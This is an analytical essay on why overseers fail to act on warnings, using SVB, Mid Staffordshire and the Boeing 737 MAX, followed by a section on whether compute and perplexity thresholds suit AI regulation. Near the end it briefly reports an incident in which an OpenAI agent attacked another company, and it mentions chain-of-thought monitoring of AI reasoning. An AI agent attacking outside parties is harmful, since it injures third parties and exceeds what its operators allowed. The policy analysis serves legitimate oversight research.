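| February 2023 | Unrealised losses had reached 110% of capital by the previous autumn | Presented SVB to the Board of Governors as an example of a bank at risk |

In June 2022, the Federal Reserve Board's own surveillance team warned that banks like Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) might have to sell bonds at large losses if depositors withdrew money, which is close to what happened nine months later. SVB's examiners had considered a full review of its interest-rate risk in 2022, but they postponed it until 2023 to examine governance and liquidity first. The plan was a defensible use of limited staff when they made it, but they should have changed it after the warning.

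Supervisors also spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have committed SVB to fixing its problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it. When it failed, SVB had an overall rating of 3, which is defined as meaning that a bank is unlikely to fail. Its ratings for liquidity and market risk were still 2, or satisfactory.

Supervisors plan their examinations around areas with poor ratings, so SVB's satisfactory rating for market risk made examining that risk less urgent. A new and more experienced team took over in 2021 and quickly found basic weaknesses, but hesitated to downgrade a bank that colleagues had rated satisfactory only months earlier. The ratings have also been useful to the bank's managers. *Ex-SVB Exec Defends Bank's Risk Appetite In FDIC Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took former executives to court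 for mismanagement, the former chief financial officer testified that SVB had consistently received satisfactory ratings.

An indicator also helped determine how closely examiners looked at SVB. Until 2021, the San Francisco Fed planned its work on the bank with a statistical model designed for banks with less than $10 billion in assets. For both 2019 and 2020, the model recommended just 50 hours on liquidity. Examiners spent more total time on the bank than the model recommended, but their hours fell from 7,919 in 2019 to 6,872 in 2020, while SVB's assets rose from almost $70 billion to over $100 billion. One employee called the recommended hours "a detrimental handcuff". In 2022, the new team spent 24,719 hours on the bank.

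Federal Reserve Board staff assessed the San Francisco Fed's supervision programmes for regional and large banks every year from 2019 to 2022, and rated them "strong" or "effective" each time.

### Why the reviews of SVB disagree

The Fed published its review in April 2023 under Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review's *Key Takeaways* list four causes. The bank's managers and directors failed to manage its risks, supervisors did not appreciate how vulnerable it was, and they did not make it fix the problems they had found. The fourth cause was that Congress had relaxed the rules for many banks in 2018, and the Fed had then reduced its requirements further and encouraged a less assertive style of supervision.

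The reviewers cited a threshold change and staff interviews as evidence for this last cause. In July 2018 the Board raised the size at which a bank came under its large-bank programme from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. In interviews, staff repeatedly described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, though no formal policy required this. They said they had dropped the 2021 enforcement action on information technology because they felt that policymakers would not pursue it.

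The Inspector General's review, published that September, focused more on how the supervisors did their jobs. It criticised the shortage of examiners with experience of large banks, the poor handover between teams and the failure to follow up the surveillance team's warnings. It also found that the first team relied on SVB's strong financial results and gave too little weight to its poor risk management, while the second concentrated on risk management and paid too little attention to the bank's worsening finances.

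Davis Polk, a law firm, argues that this difference matters for policy. On its reading, the Inspector General blamed the 2018 law only for weak supervision while SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, and did not blame a less assertive culture. If so, there would be little reason to tighten the rules for banks above $100 billion. This reading is broadly fair, but it overstates the gap between the reviews. The Inspector General also found that officials were slow to prepare SVB for the stricter rules, partly because they did not want to seem to be applying them early, which is close to the reluctance that Barr's reviewers described.

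A third review, which Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, commissioned from an outside consultancy, Starling, has reopened the argument. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* says the new review was needed because internal staff had carried out the first one quickly and with a limited scope. Bowman announced preliminary findings in September 2026. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling concluded that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's main vulnerabilities by March 2022. It blamed their delay in acting partly on a longstanding "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and partly on confusion about who could make decisions. It cleared the 2018 changes and Randal Quarles, vice chair for supervision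 until October 2021.

Quarles left before the worst warnings, but supervisors dropped the enforcement action and issued the generous ratings of May 2021 while he was in office, and those ratings later made it harder for the new team to downgrade the bank. Starling's independence is also in dispute. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) describes the firm as deeply connected to Quarles and notes that Bowman herself had voted for the deregulation in question. In Barr's review, Fed staff were examining the Fed's own work and had an interest in blaming the policies they had been told to follow. The preliminary Starling report adds little new evidence so far because it mainly assesses three earlier government reviews, as Campbell (2026) points out in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*.

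In October 2026 Bowman said that none of the 54 findings issued to SVB since 2019 had addressed its core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. Taken literally, this conflicts with the Fed's table, which lists findings on liquidity stress tests and interest-rate models. But in those findings supervisors told SVB to improve its methods and did not order it to hold more cash or reduce its exposure to higher rates, so her criticism is largely fair.

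All three reviews agree that the supervisors acted too late. They could have acted on the bond losses and failed stress tests already in their files without predicting how fast the run would be. Their one good excuse is that nobody had seen a large bank lose $42 billion in a single day. When Washington Mutual failed in 2008, depositors took out $19 billion over 16 days.

### Mid Staffordshire

Between 2005 and early 2009, Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands gave many patients appalling care. Staff left some without help to eat, drink or reach a toilet, and receptionists without medical training judged how urgently new patients in the emergency department needed treatment. Several public bodies oversaw the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital. Robert Francis, a senior barrister, led a public inquiry into why none of them had stopped the poor care.

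The warnings had built up over several years:

- The trust had the top rating of three stars in 2003 and lost it in 2004.
- In 2006–07 it cut more than 150 posts to save money while preparing to apply for foundation status, which gives successful trusts more independence.
- In April 2007 the research company Dr Foster published a mortality ratio of 127 for the trust, meaning that 27% more patients had died than expected.
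- That year Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, reported that colleagues were falsifying waiting times to meet the four-hour target. Managers did not resolve her complaint.
- By the end of 2007, relatives of patients who had died were campaigning publicly.

The strategic health authority, which managed the performance of local hospitals on behalf of the Department of Health, was best placed to put these together. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013) found that the authority put targets before patients and relied too heavily on assurances from the trust's board. When the trust missed its emergency waiting targets, the authority pressed it to improve the figures without looking for the underlying cause. The authority accepted action plans too readily and never connected what it knew about the trust's money and staffing with the likely effect on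 care.

The authority responded to the death rates by looking for errors in the data. Such errors could have explained the figures, because a mortality ratio compares actual deaths with the number expected from patients' recorded illnesses. If clerks leave illnesses out, the expected number is too low and the ratio is too high. Suppose 120 patients die at a hospital where 100 deaths would be expected from the records, giving a ratio of 120. If 115 would have been expected from complete records, the true ratio is only 104. But poor care would also raise the ratio, and the authority could have had doctors read the case notes of patients who had died to find out which explanation was right. Instead it concentrated on coding and on rebutting the figures, and saw its job as defending the trust against the Healthcare Commission, then the national inspectorate. In Bevan and Hood's terms, the ratio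 was a "tin opener", a reason to investigate, but the authority argued about its accuracy as a "dial", a direct measure of performance.

The authority had few people to investigate with. The regional bodies it replaced had employed about 2,000 staff each, while the government capped the new authorities at 75. After a merger in 2006, the one responsible for Stafford had one and a half employees for each organisation it oversaw. The government also told authorities to rely on outside assessments, leave high performers alone and let organisations manage their own performance. Francis had little doubt that small budgets and constant reorganisation seriously limited what the authorities could do, although the chairman of the one that covered Stafford before 2006 told him that it had had enough staff. Francis also criticised the authority's judgement, because it knew that it lacked information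 about the quality of care and should therefore have been more alert to warning signs.

The trust gained foundation status on February 1, 2008. Monitor, the regulator that granted it, looked mainly at finances and governance, and did not know that the Healthcare Commission had become concerned about the trust's death rates. The Commission announced an investigation the following month and published its damning report a year later. Foundation status was a reward for apparently good performance, but it also weakened oversight. The strategic health authority could give directions to ordinary NHS trusts but not to foundation trusts, so it lost a power it might have used to correct the trust's failings.

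### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs. On each flight, a faulty sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

Before the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018, Boeing knew much more about the danger of MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, than the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In its final report, published in September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a 2012 simulator session, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety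 case assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The FAA had delegated part of its certification work to Boeing employees, and those who knew about the test did not tell the agency. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2021 that FAA staff did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash.

After that crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive on November 7 on how pilots should respond if the system malfunctioned. In early December, its staff estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software wasn't changed. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

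The estimate is less damning than it sounds, because it covered decades of flying by a fleet that Boeing expected to grow into the thousands, and only a few hundred were in service that winter. An official could have worked out that another crash in the few months before the fix was unlikely, particularly if the directive helped pilots cope with the fault. But that conclusion relied on pilots recognising it and recovering in time, and the Lion Air crash had just given the FAA strong reason to doubt that they would.

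Two days after the second crash, the FAA said it still had no basis for grounding the aircraft, although China, the European Union and others had already done so. The FAA grounded it on March 13. The House committee blamed commercial pressure and concealment at Boeing, and the conflict of interest of Boeing employees who checked the company's work on the FAA's behalf. It also documented cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts.

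### Where each chain broke

For a warning to prevent harm, somebody has to notice the problem, interpret it correctly, and report it to a person with the power to act, who then has to make the company or hospital fix it.

| | Silicon Valley Bank | Mid Staffordshire | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Examiners saw the limit breaches by 2020 | Death rates and complaints were available; data on quality was thin | The FAA did not understand MCAS before the first crash |
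| Interpreting | Supervisors treated the dangers mainly as weaknesses in the bank's methods | The authority treated high death rates as a coding problem | The FAA judged the risk acceptable until Boeing had a fix |
| Passing on | Surveillance warnings did not change the examiners' plans | The Healthcare Commission's concerns did not reach Monitor | Boeing employees withheld test results from the FAA |
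| Enforcing | The agreement was still in draft after seven months | The authority accepted action plans | The FAA grounded the aircraft only after the second crash |

More information would have helped most in the Boeing case, at least before the first crash. If the FAA had known about the simulator test, it might have questioned the design before the plane carried any passengers. Supervisors at SVB already knew about the breached limits and the failed stress tests, and their own colleagues had warned them, so more information would have helped least there. At Stafford, the missing evidence was in the hospital's case notes, and the authority could have asked for it.

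Officials misread the warnings in all three cases, and each time they had a reassuring explanation that was at least plausible. SVB might only have needed to arrange new ways to borrow against its bonds. Stafford's clerks might have recorded illnesses badly, and pilots who had read the directive might have been able to control the aircraft. Officials erred by relying on these explanations before anyone had tested them. The Fed scheduled its check of SVB's assumptions for the following year, the health authority set out to rebut the death rates, and the FAA let scheduled flights continue without first testing whether pilots could control the aircraft.

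## Under what conditions do warnings go unanswered?

An official who receives a warning can err by acting on a false alarm, which wastes money and may harm a blameless company, or by ignoring a true alarm, which lets a disaster happen. Let F be the loss from a false alarm, M the loss from a missed disaster, and p the probability that the disaster is coming. Waiting has an expected loss of pM. If action always prevents the disaster, and only mistakes count as losses, acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)F. Acting is therefore better when p exceeds F/(F + M).

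Suppose that for society the harm from a false alarm (F) is 1 and the harm from a missed disaster (M) is 49. Society should then want action whenever the probability of disaster is above 1/50, or 2%. But superiors, politicians and newspapers may blame the official who decides equally for either mistake, in which case the official does best to wait until the probability reaches 50%. Even a diligent, honest official who judges the risk correctly would then leave a warning that implies a 10% chance of disaster unanswered. Society's average loss would be 4.9 units from waiting, compared with 0.9 from acting.

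An official may be blamed more for a false alarm than for a missed disaster. A company complains about a false alarm at once, whereas a disaster may come years later, when the official has changed jobs and many others share the blame. If a false alarm brought three times as much blame, the official would wait to act until a disaster was 75% likely. Moriarty (2025), in *Risk and Responsibility*, argues that people give too much weight to the risks they can see most easily. She was a senior official in Britain's transport department in 2012, when its competition to run the West Coast rail line collapsed. Her colleagues were so worried about delay that they missed errors in their analysis.

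Officials can also check a warning before taking full action. If a check costs 0.1 units and reliably shows in time whether the warning is true, it is worth making whenever the probability of disaster is above about 0.2%. A warning far too weak to justify closing a bank may therefore still justify asking it some questions. If full action prevents only half of disasters, the probability above which society should take it rises only from about 2% to about 4%.

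On this account, a warning can go unanswered because officials underestimate the probability of harm, because they demand too high a probability before acting, or because nobody with the power to act weighs the risk of acting on a false alarm against the risk of ignoring a true one.

### How danger comes to seem normal

The sociologist Barry Turner was among the first to study missed warnings systematically. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) compared public inquiries into three major disasters. Each disaster had what he called an incubation period, in which events that contradicted people's beliefs about a hazard accumulated for years without anyone noticing or understanding them. Then another event set off the disaster and revealed what had been wrong.

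The retrospective *Barry Turner* gives Turner's reasons why people miss such events. They hold rigid beliefs about where danger lies, dismiss complaints from outsiders, lose information in complicated organisations, and are reluctant to fear the worst. A "decoy", a real problem that distracts them from a bigger one, may also play a part. The many findings on computer systems at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) fit the description of a decoy well.

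Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, explained how people can watch a danger closely and still get used to it. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings in the shuttle's booster rockets had come back from earlier flights with damage that the design did not allow for. Engineers studied the damage, made repairs and judged the remaining risk acceptable. When the shuttle then returned safely, the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next flight.

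Vaughan, in *System Effects*, found the same process behind the loss of Columbia 17 years later, which began when a piece of foam struck the shuttle. In both cases the warnings were hard to read at the time:

- Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem.
- Some were weak, because the damage was unusual but so were the circumstances, which seemed unlikely to recur.
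- Others became routine. Damage occurred so often that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

Safe flights were weaker evidence that the shuttle was safe than they seemed. NASA had completed 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster. Even if each flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would have been a 38% chance of completing all 24 safely.

Vaughan notes that NASA always stopped flights to fix problems that clearly threatened to destroy the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct. But the same managers, under the same pressure to launch on schedule, would not stop for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be tolerating. Normalisation therefore seems most dangerous for warnings that are serious enough to justify inquiry but don't look like emergencies.

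Organisations may not heed a warning even when it comes as a disaster. In *Organisational Learning From Crisis*, a thesis on British football, Elliott criticised Turner's account of how organisations readjust after an inquiry. He argued that clubs and authorities changed their working practices little after the disasters at Bolton in 1946, Ibrox in 1971, and Bradford and Heysel in 1985.

### Dependence on the people under scrutiny

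NASA had several layers of safety oversight, and people across the agency knew about the problems with the O-rings and the foam, but nobody intervened. Vaughan attributes this to "structural secrecy", meaning that an organisation's structure can hide how serious a problem is even when no individual conceals anything.

Before each launch, NASA held a four-stage review that was open to all and deliberately adversarial. But the senior people at the top stages relied on the project engineers for their data and analysis. Once the engineers found the damage acceptable, each stage passed that conclusion up to the next. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority, lost people to budget cuts and could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel was independent, but it visited infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers classed it as serious.

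The commission that investigated Challenger told NASA to create a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all safety work. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and safety staff at the space centres depended for funding on the activities they oversaw. The Columbia investigators found this arrangement still in place in 2003. The FAA similarly depended on Boeing's employees when it certified the 737 MAX.

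### What makes officials wait

Officials who know about a danger may still demand proof before they act. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers warned about low temperatures before Challenger's launch but did not have enough data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe. Vaughan's account of the official inquiry adds that managers and engineers had never carefully analysed the shuttle's flight history, so the data the managers wanted were not ready that night.

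It is reasonable to demand proof before officials fine or close a company, since the company may be innocent and a court may have to agree. It makes much less sense to demand proof before they open an inquiry, because an inquiry is how they get it. SVB's supervisors also felt pressure to have more proof before acting.

Requiring several offices to agree also makes warnings more likely to go unanswered. If four offices must all approve an action, and each independently has an 80% chance of supporting it when it is justified, they will act in only 41% of justified cases. Letting any one of them act alone would raise this to 99.8%, but it would also produce more false alarms. If each office independently has a 10% chance of wrongly supporting action, at least one of the four will do so in 34% of cases where nothing is wrong. A sensible compromise might let any office open an inquiry but require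 agreement for harsher measures.

Real offices share information and assumptions, so they are likely to miss the same things. Turner remarked that organisations coordinate by getting decision-makers to agree that "they will all neglect the same kinds of consideration". There is less direct evidence on consensus requirements than on the other conditions, though the latest review of SVB blamed confusion about who could make decisions.

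After a good rating, inaction is the default, because an official who wants to downgrade the company has to explain what changed, while repeating last year's rating takes little explanation. A good rating can also reduce scrutiny directly. In the United States, only banks with one of the two best ratings qualify for examinations that alternate between state and federal examiners, so these banks see the stricter federal examiners less often.

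Political signals can make organizations even less likely to act on a warning. NASA's managers knew that Congress decided their budget every year and that launching on schedule helped them get it, so no politician had to tell them to accept damaged seals. A government's campaign to reduce burdens on business makes a false alarm more embarrassing for a regulator, even if it changes none of the regulator's formal powers.

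### When nobody owns the decision

Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, failed in September 2008. Two federal bodies, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), had overseen it. A congressional investigation attributed the failure largely to their inconsistent oversight, which had delayed corrective action. At Mid Staffordshire, too, the inspectorate's concerns never reached the regulator that was about to reward the trust.

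A warning can reach the top of a single organisation without anyone being asked to make a decision. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, part of its 2023 review, describes a briefing of the Board of Governors less than a month before SVB failed. Staff told the governors that banks with large unrealised losses faced "significant safety and soundness risks". The next steps they discussed were training for examiners, a public question-and-answer session and some articles. Although the reviewers concluded that staff had identified the main risks and passed them upwards, they could not tell how this had affected supervision.

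In *Recognising and Responding to Early Warning Signs in Public Sector Bodies* (2025), Britain's Committee on Standards in Public Life, which then advised the prime minister on ethical standards, examined why public bodies respond so slowly to signs of trouble. It drew on inquiries into scandals such as the Grenfell Tower fire and the Post Office's wrongful prosecutions. It found that organisations had repeatedly failed to act on concerns from staff and the public, to learn from similar incidents, and to share signs of a developing risk. Their boards often had a poor grasp of the problems, and the organisations tended to be defensive.

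The Committee's chair, Chalmers (2025), said in *Early Warning Signs report launch* that in public scandals, often "someone knew". He wanted organisations to assess leaders on how well they deal with problems, not on how well they make problems go away. In the decision rule, this would increase the official's loss from a missed disaster and reduce the loss from a false alarm. He also warned against penalising leaders who report problems to other bodies, since this would give them a reason to keep quiet.

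Moriarty tried something similar after the rail competition collapsed, when she ran the department's rail work. When staff brought her a risk, she told them they had done their job and that she and her superiors were now responsible for deciding what to do. This lets staff report a danger without taking the blame for a false alarm, and it makes clear who has to decide.

The Committee's conclusions are plausible, but they come from inquiries into failures, a public consultation and conversations with senior people such as police chiefs and hospital leaders. The Committee did not compare organisations that missed warnings with similar ones that acted on them.

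### Different examiners in the same banks

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) made such a comparison, using examinations from 1996 to 2010. The Riegle Act of 1994 let state and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Both used the same rules and the same rating scale, from 1 (best) to 5. Because the examiners alternated on a fixed schedule, federal examiners did not systematically visit when a bank was in worse shape. This made it possible to compare how strictly state and federal examiners treated the same bank.

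Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and 69% of those to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so they partly reversed the federal decisions. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also set aside more capital and reported more bad loans after federal examinations. Their lending did not grow more slowly, so at least in the short run, stricter supervision did not have the effect that its opponents might fear most.

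Agarwal and colleagues tested several explanations for the states' leniency:

| Change in the state or bank, by one standard deviation | Effect on state examiners' leniency relative to federal examiners |
|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | About 50% greater |
| Larger bank | About 30% greater |
| Fewer examiners moving to jobs in finance | About 25% greater |
| Slower growth in local house prices | About 20% greater |
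| Less spending on training | About 10% greater |

The result for unemployment fits the decision rule. A state official who downgrades a bank in a recession may put local people out of work, so a false alarm seems most harmful when banks are most likely to be in trouble.

The evidence that dependence on banks makes regulators lenient is mixed. States that sent more examiners into finance were stricter, whereas they should have been more lenient if examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these states had better examiners. Their 2012 working paper listed capture by the industry as a partial explanation, but the later version found no support for corruption, including this "revolving door". States collect larger fees from larger banks, which could explain their leniency towards them, but so could the fact that large banks employ more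 local people and are harder to understand.

The 1994 law is evidence about political pressure to reduce burdens. When banks moved from federal examinations every cycle to alternating ones, their ratings improved compared with those of similar banks outside the scheme, and they reported fewer bad loans. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as softer supervision. The stricter examiner's view had presumably prevailed under the old arrangement, but a lenient examiner could undo it under the new one.

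Leniency also seems to have had consequences. A bank was 40% more likely to become a "problem bank" later when the past gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger. This held after the researchers controlled for the bank's earlier ratings and for how much the examiners disagreed in either direction. However, examiners decide which banks count as problem banks, by rating them 4 or 5. Actual bank failures were also more common in states with more lenient examiners, but those states may have differed in other ways. The researchers accept that these patterns do not prove that leniency caused the trouble, and that the ideal number of problem banks is not zero.

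### The problem of hindsight

Most of the other evidence comes from investigations of disasters. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex systems, objected that such investigations leave out systems that had the same features but never failed. If most successful regulators also tolerate repeated deviations and rely on companies for information, these conditions explain little about why others fail.

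It is also hard to tell how serious a warning is. Several smaller banks ranked above SVB on the Federal Reserve's June 2022 list of banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to their capital. To judge how strong a warning SVB's ranking was, one would need to know what happened to all of these banks. Moriarty, who now runs the charity Citizens Advice, says that each complaint about a local branch might be the first sign of a serious failure or might mean nothing, and that there is always a plausible explanation.

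The strength of the objection depends on how often safe companies set off the same warning. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 10 will fail, and an inquiry later finds that 9 of those 10 had set off a particular warning. The table shows two possibilities for the other 990. As before, a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed disaster as 49.

| | Warning is fairly rare | Warning is common |
|---|---|---|
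| Safe companies with the warning | 198 (20%) | 594 (60%) |
| Chance that a company with the warning fails | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| Cost of false alarms if officials always act | 198 | 594 |
| Cost of the disasters they prevent | 441 | 441 |

In the first case, officials should act on every warning, even though more than 95% of the flagged companies are safe. In the second, they should not act on this warning alone, though a check that takes little effort could be worthwhile. The inquiry looked only at companies that failed, so its evidence is the same in both cases. Inaction can therefore be wrong even when many flagged companies never fail, but an inquiry cannot show that it was wrong without also examining those companies.

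A fair test would start with warnings instead of disasters. Researchers would collect every warning a regulator received over several years, including those that came to nothing. Experts who did not know the outcomes would estimate how serious each warning looked at the time. The researchers would then record what officials did and how quickly, and check whether officials responded less often when, for example, several offices had to agree.

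Researchers would also have to account for successful interventions. If officials act on a true warning and prevent a disaster, the company survives and the warning looks like a false alarm. A simple count would then make the best regulators look overcautious. To avoid this, researchers need to compare similar companies that were treated differently for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they were. The examination calendar made this comparison possible for American banks, but that study measured how strictly examiners rated banks in general, not how they answered particular warnings.

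## Do the indicators used for AI developers still track the risk?

Officials who oversee AI developers get most of their warnings from indicators, such as how much compute went into a model, how well it predicts text, how it scores on tests, and whether it has reached a limit its developer set. Some of these indicators have become less reliable, and so far obsolescence explains more of the decline than gaming does. Obsolescence is a form of misspecification in which technology has changed so much that an indicator no longer picks out what it used to. This difference matters because an overseer can update an obsolete indicator, but a developer that games one indicator will probably game its replacement too.

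### Why legislators chose 10^26 operations

Until about 2024, developers made models more capable mainly by using more compute for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this suited regulators because pretraining required scarce chips and a lot of energy, so they could track which companies were scaling up. They could also roughly predict a new model's capabilities from the resources used to train it.

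The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which used it as an interim threshold for reporting to the federal government. Outside estimates put every model then on the market below it, so it would cover the next generation of models but not existing ones. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators kept the number, and New York and Illinois followed. The threshold was a guess about which models would be the most advanced, and it did not correspond to any measured level of danger.

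Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan also thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He attributed this to better training methods, which had contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs had.

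A threshold can quickly lose its value at this pace. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that needed 10^26 operations when California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 would need about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 a year after that. With these invented numbers, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would keep models of that capability covered for only about two years.

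Nothing suggests that Anthropic limited the compute used to train its models in order to escape the law. Compute is expensive, so a company would want to use less of it anyway. Anthropic has also been asking since June 2026 to lower the threshold to 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. The compute threshold is therefore clearly obsolete, but the possibility that developers are gaming it is still only a fear.

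### What falls below the threshold

SB 53 uses the number to define both frontier developers and the "frontier models" that most of their duties concern. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model. If it is also a large developer, its safety framework must cover its frontier models.

The act counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications towards the total, along with the original training run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed to a clarification that Anthropic's figures also include this later training. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore seem to fall below the threshold even under the act's way of counting.

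This leaves two gaps:

- A company that has never begun to train a model above 10^26 operations is not a frontier developer, however capable its models are.
- A company that is a frontier developer can release a model below 10^26 without a transparency report. Its framework need not cover the model, and an incident involving the model would not count as a critical safety incident.

Anthropic presumably falls into the second gap. One model trained above the threshold is enough for it to be covered, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on LessWrong, noted that the word "most" leaves room for its largest models to have used more compute. Anthropic also publishes safety documents for smaller models, but SB 53 would not let the Attorney General penalise it for stopping.

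McCandlish said relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left outside regulation the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI agent attacked another company. It is unclear how he knows this, since he also said Anthropic cannot see its competitors' training data. A lower threshold might not have helped much, because most of the incident definitions require someone to have been harmed.

The EU's rules have a smaller gap because their threshold is lower and the Commission can designate models below it. The EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53's definition does not mention. A Claude model could easily be subject to the EU's heaviest duties for general-purpose models but not to California's.

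### The supercomputer precedent

American officials had a similar problem in the 1990s, when they required licences to export powerful computers. They measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and raised the limit from 195 MTOPS in 1991 to 85,000 about a decade later, nearly doubling it every year on average. Each time they raised it, ordinary commercial machines caught up. Buyers could also link several uncontrolled computers together to match a controlled one. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure.

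Better hardware made the export limit cover too many computers, so officials had to keep raising it. Compute thresholds for AI models have so far had the opposite problem. Better training methods have made the 10^26 threshold cover too few models, so Anthropic wants legislators to lower it. If cheaper chips also bring unremarkable models above the threshold, no single threshold will cover the right models. Officials could change the export limit by regulation, but California's legislature would have to amend the act.

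### The case for keeping compute as a first filter

Compute still has advantages over other indicators. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before a training run starts, so it can tell in advance whether a law will apply. Unlike a test result, the figure does not depend on who writes the test or how hard anyone tries to make the model perform well. Kaplan says compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need a lot of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But the size of a single training run is no longer a good guide to what the model can do.

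A compute threshold is therefore best used to pick out companies. Few can afford even one training run above 10^26 operations, and those that can are mostly the ones a regulator should watch. SB 53 does this reasonably well, but it is wrong to use the same number to decide which of a company's models matter.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to lowering the threshold. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said on November 30 that a threshold of 10^25 could burden smaller developers and help better-funded competitors. He put leading models at around 10^27 operations, which is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic disclosed four days later about most Claude models. His concern about small companies is more persuasive, though a revenue test like the one in the state laws would spare most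 of them the heavier duties.

### Perplexity as an alternative

If developers keep getting more out of the same compute, a regulator could measure what the compute produced rather than the compute itself. In a November 2026 post on OpenAI's website, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed doing this with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it was not trained on.

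A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. If the text has N tokens, the model's average loss is:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token that came next)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared. L is called the log-perplexity or pretraining loss, and perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0.

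GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, has a loss of 0.761. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 did about as well as a model that always gave the right token a probability of 37%, and Astra did about as well as one that always gave it 47%.

Pachocki mainly argues that small reductions in loss have brought large and unexpected new abilities. GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models became very strong at mathematics and cybersecurity, and at about 0.76 they began to solve important open problems in mathematics. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more abilities to emerge at around 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

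Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements". No developer would cross a limit until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Perplexity has the advantages that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning and that, unlike an exam, it doesn't run out of hard questions.

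There may not be much time to agree on a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times faster than before. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about eleven weeks and 0.68 in about four months.

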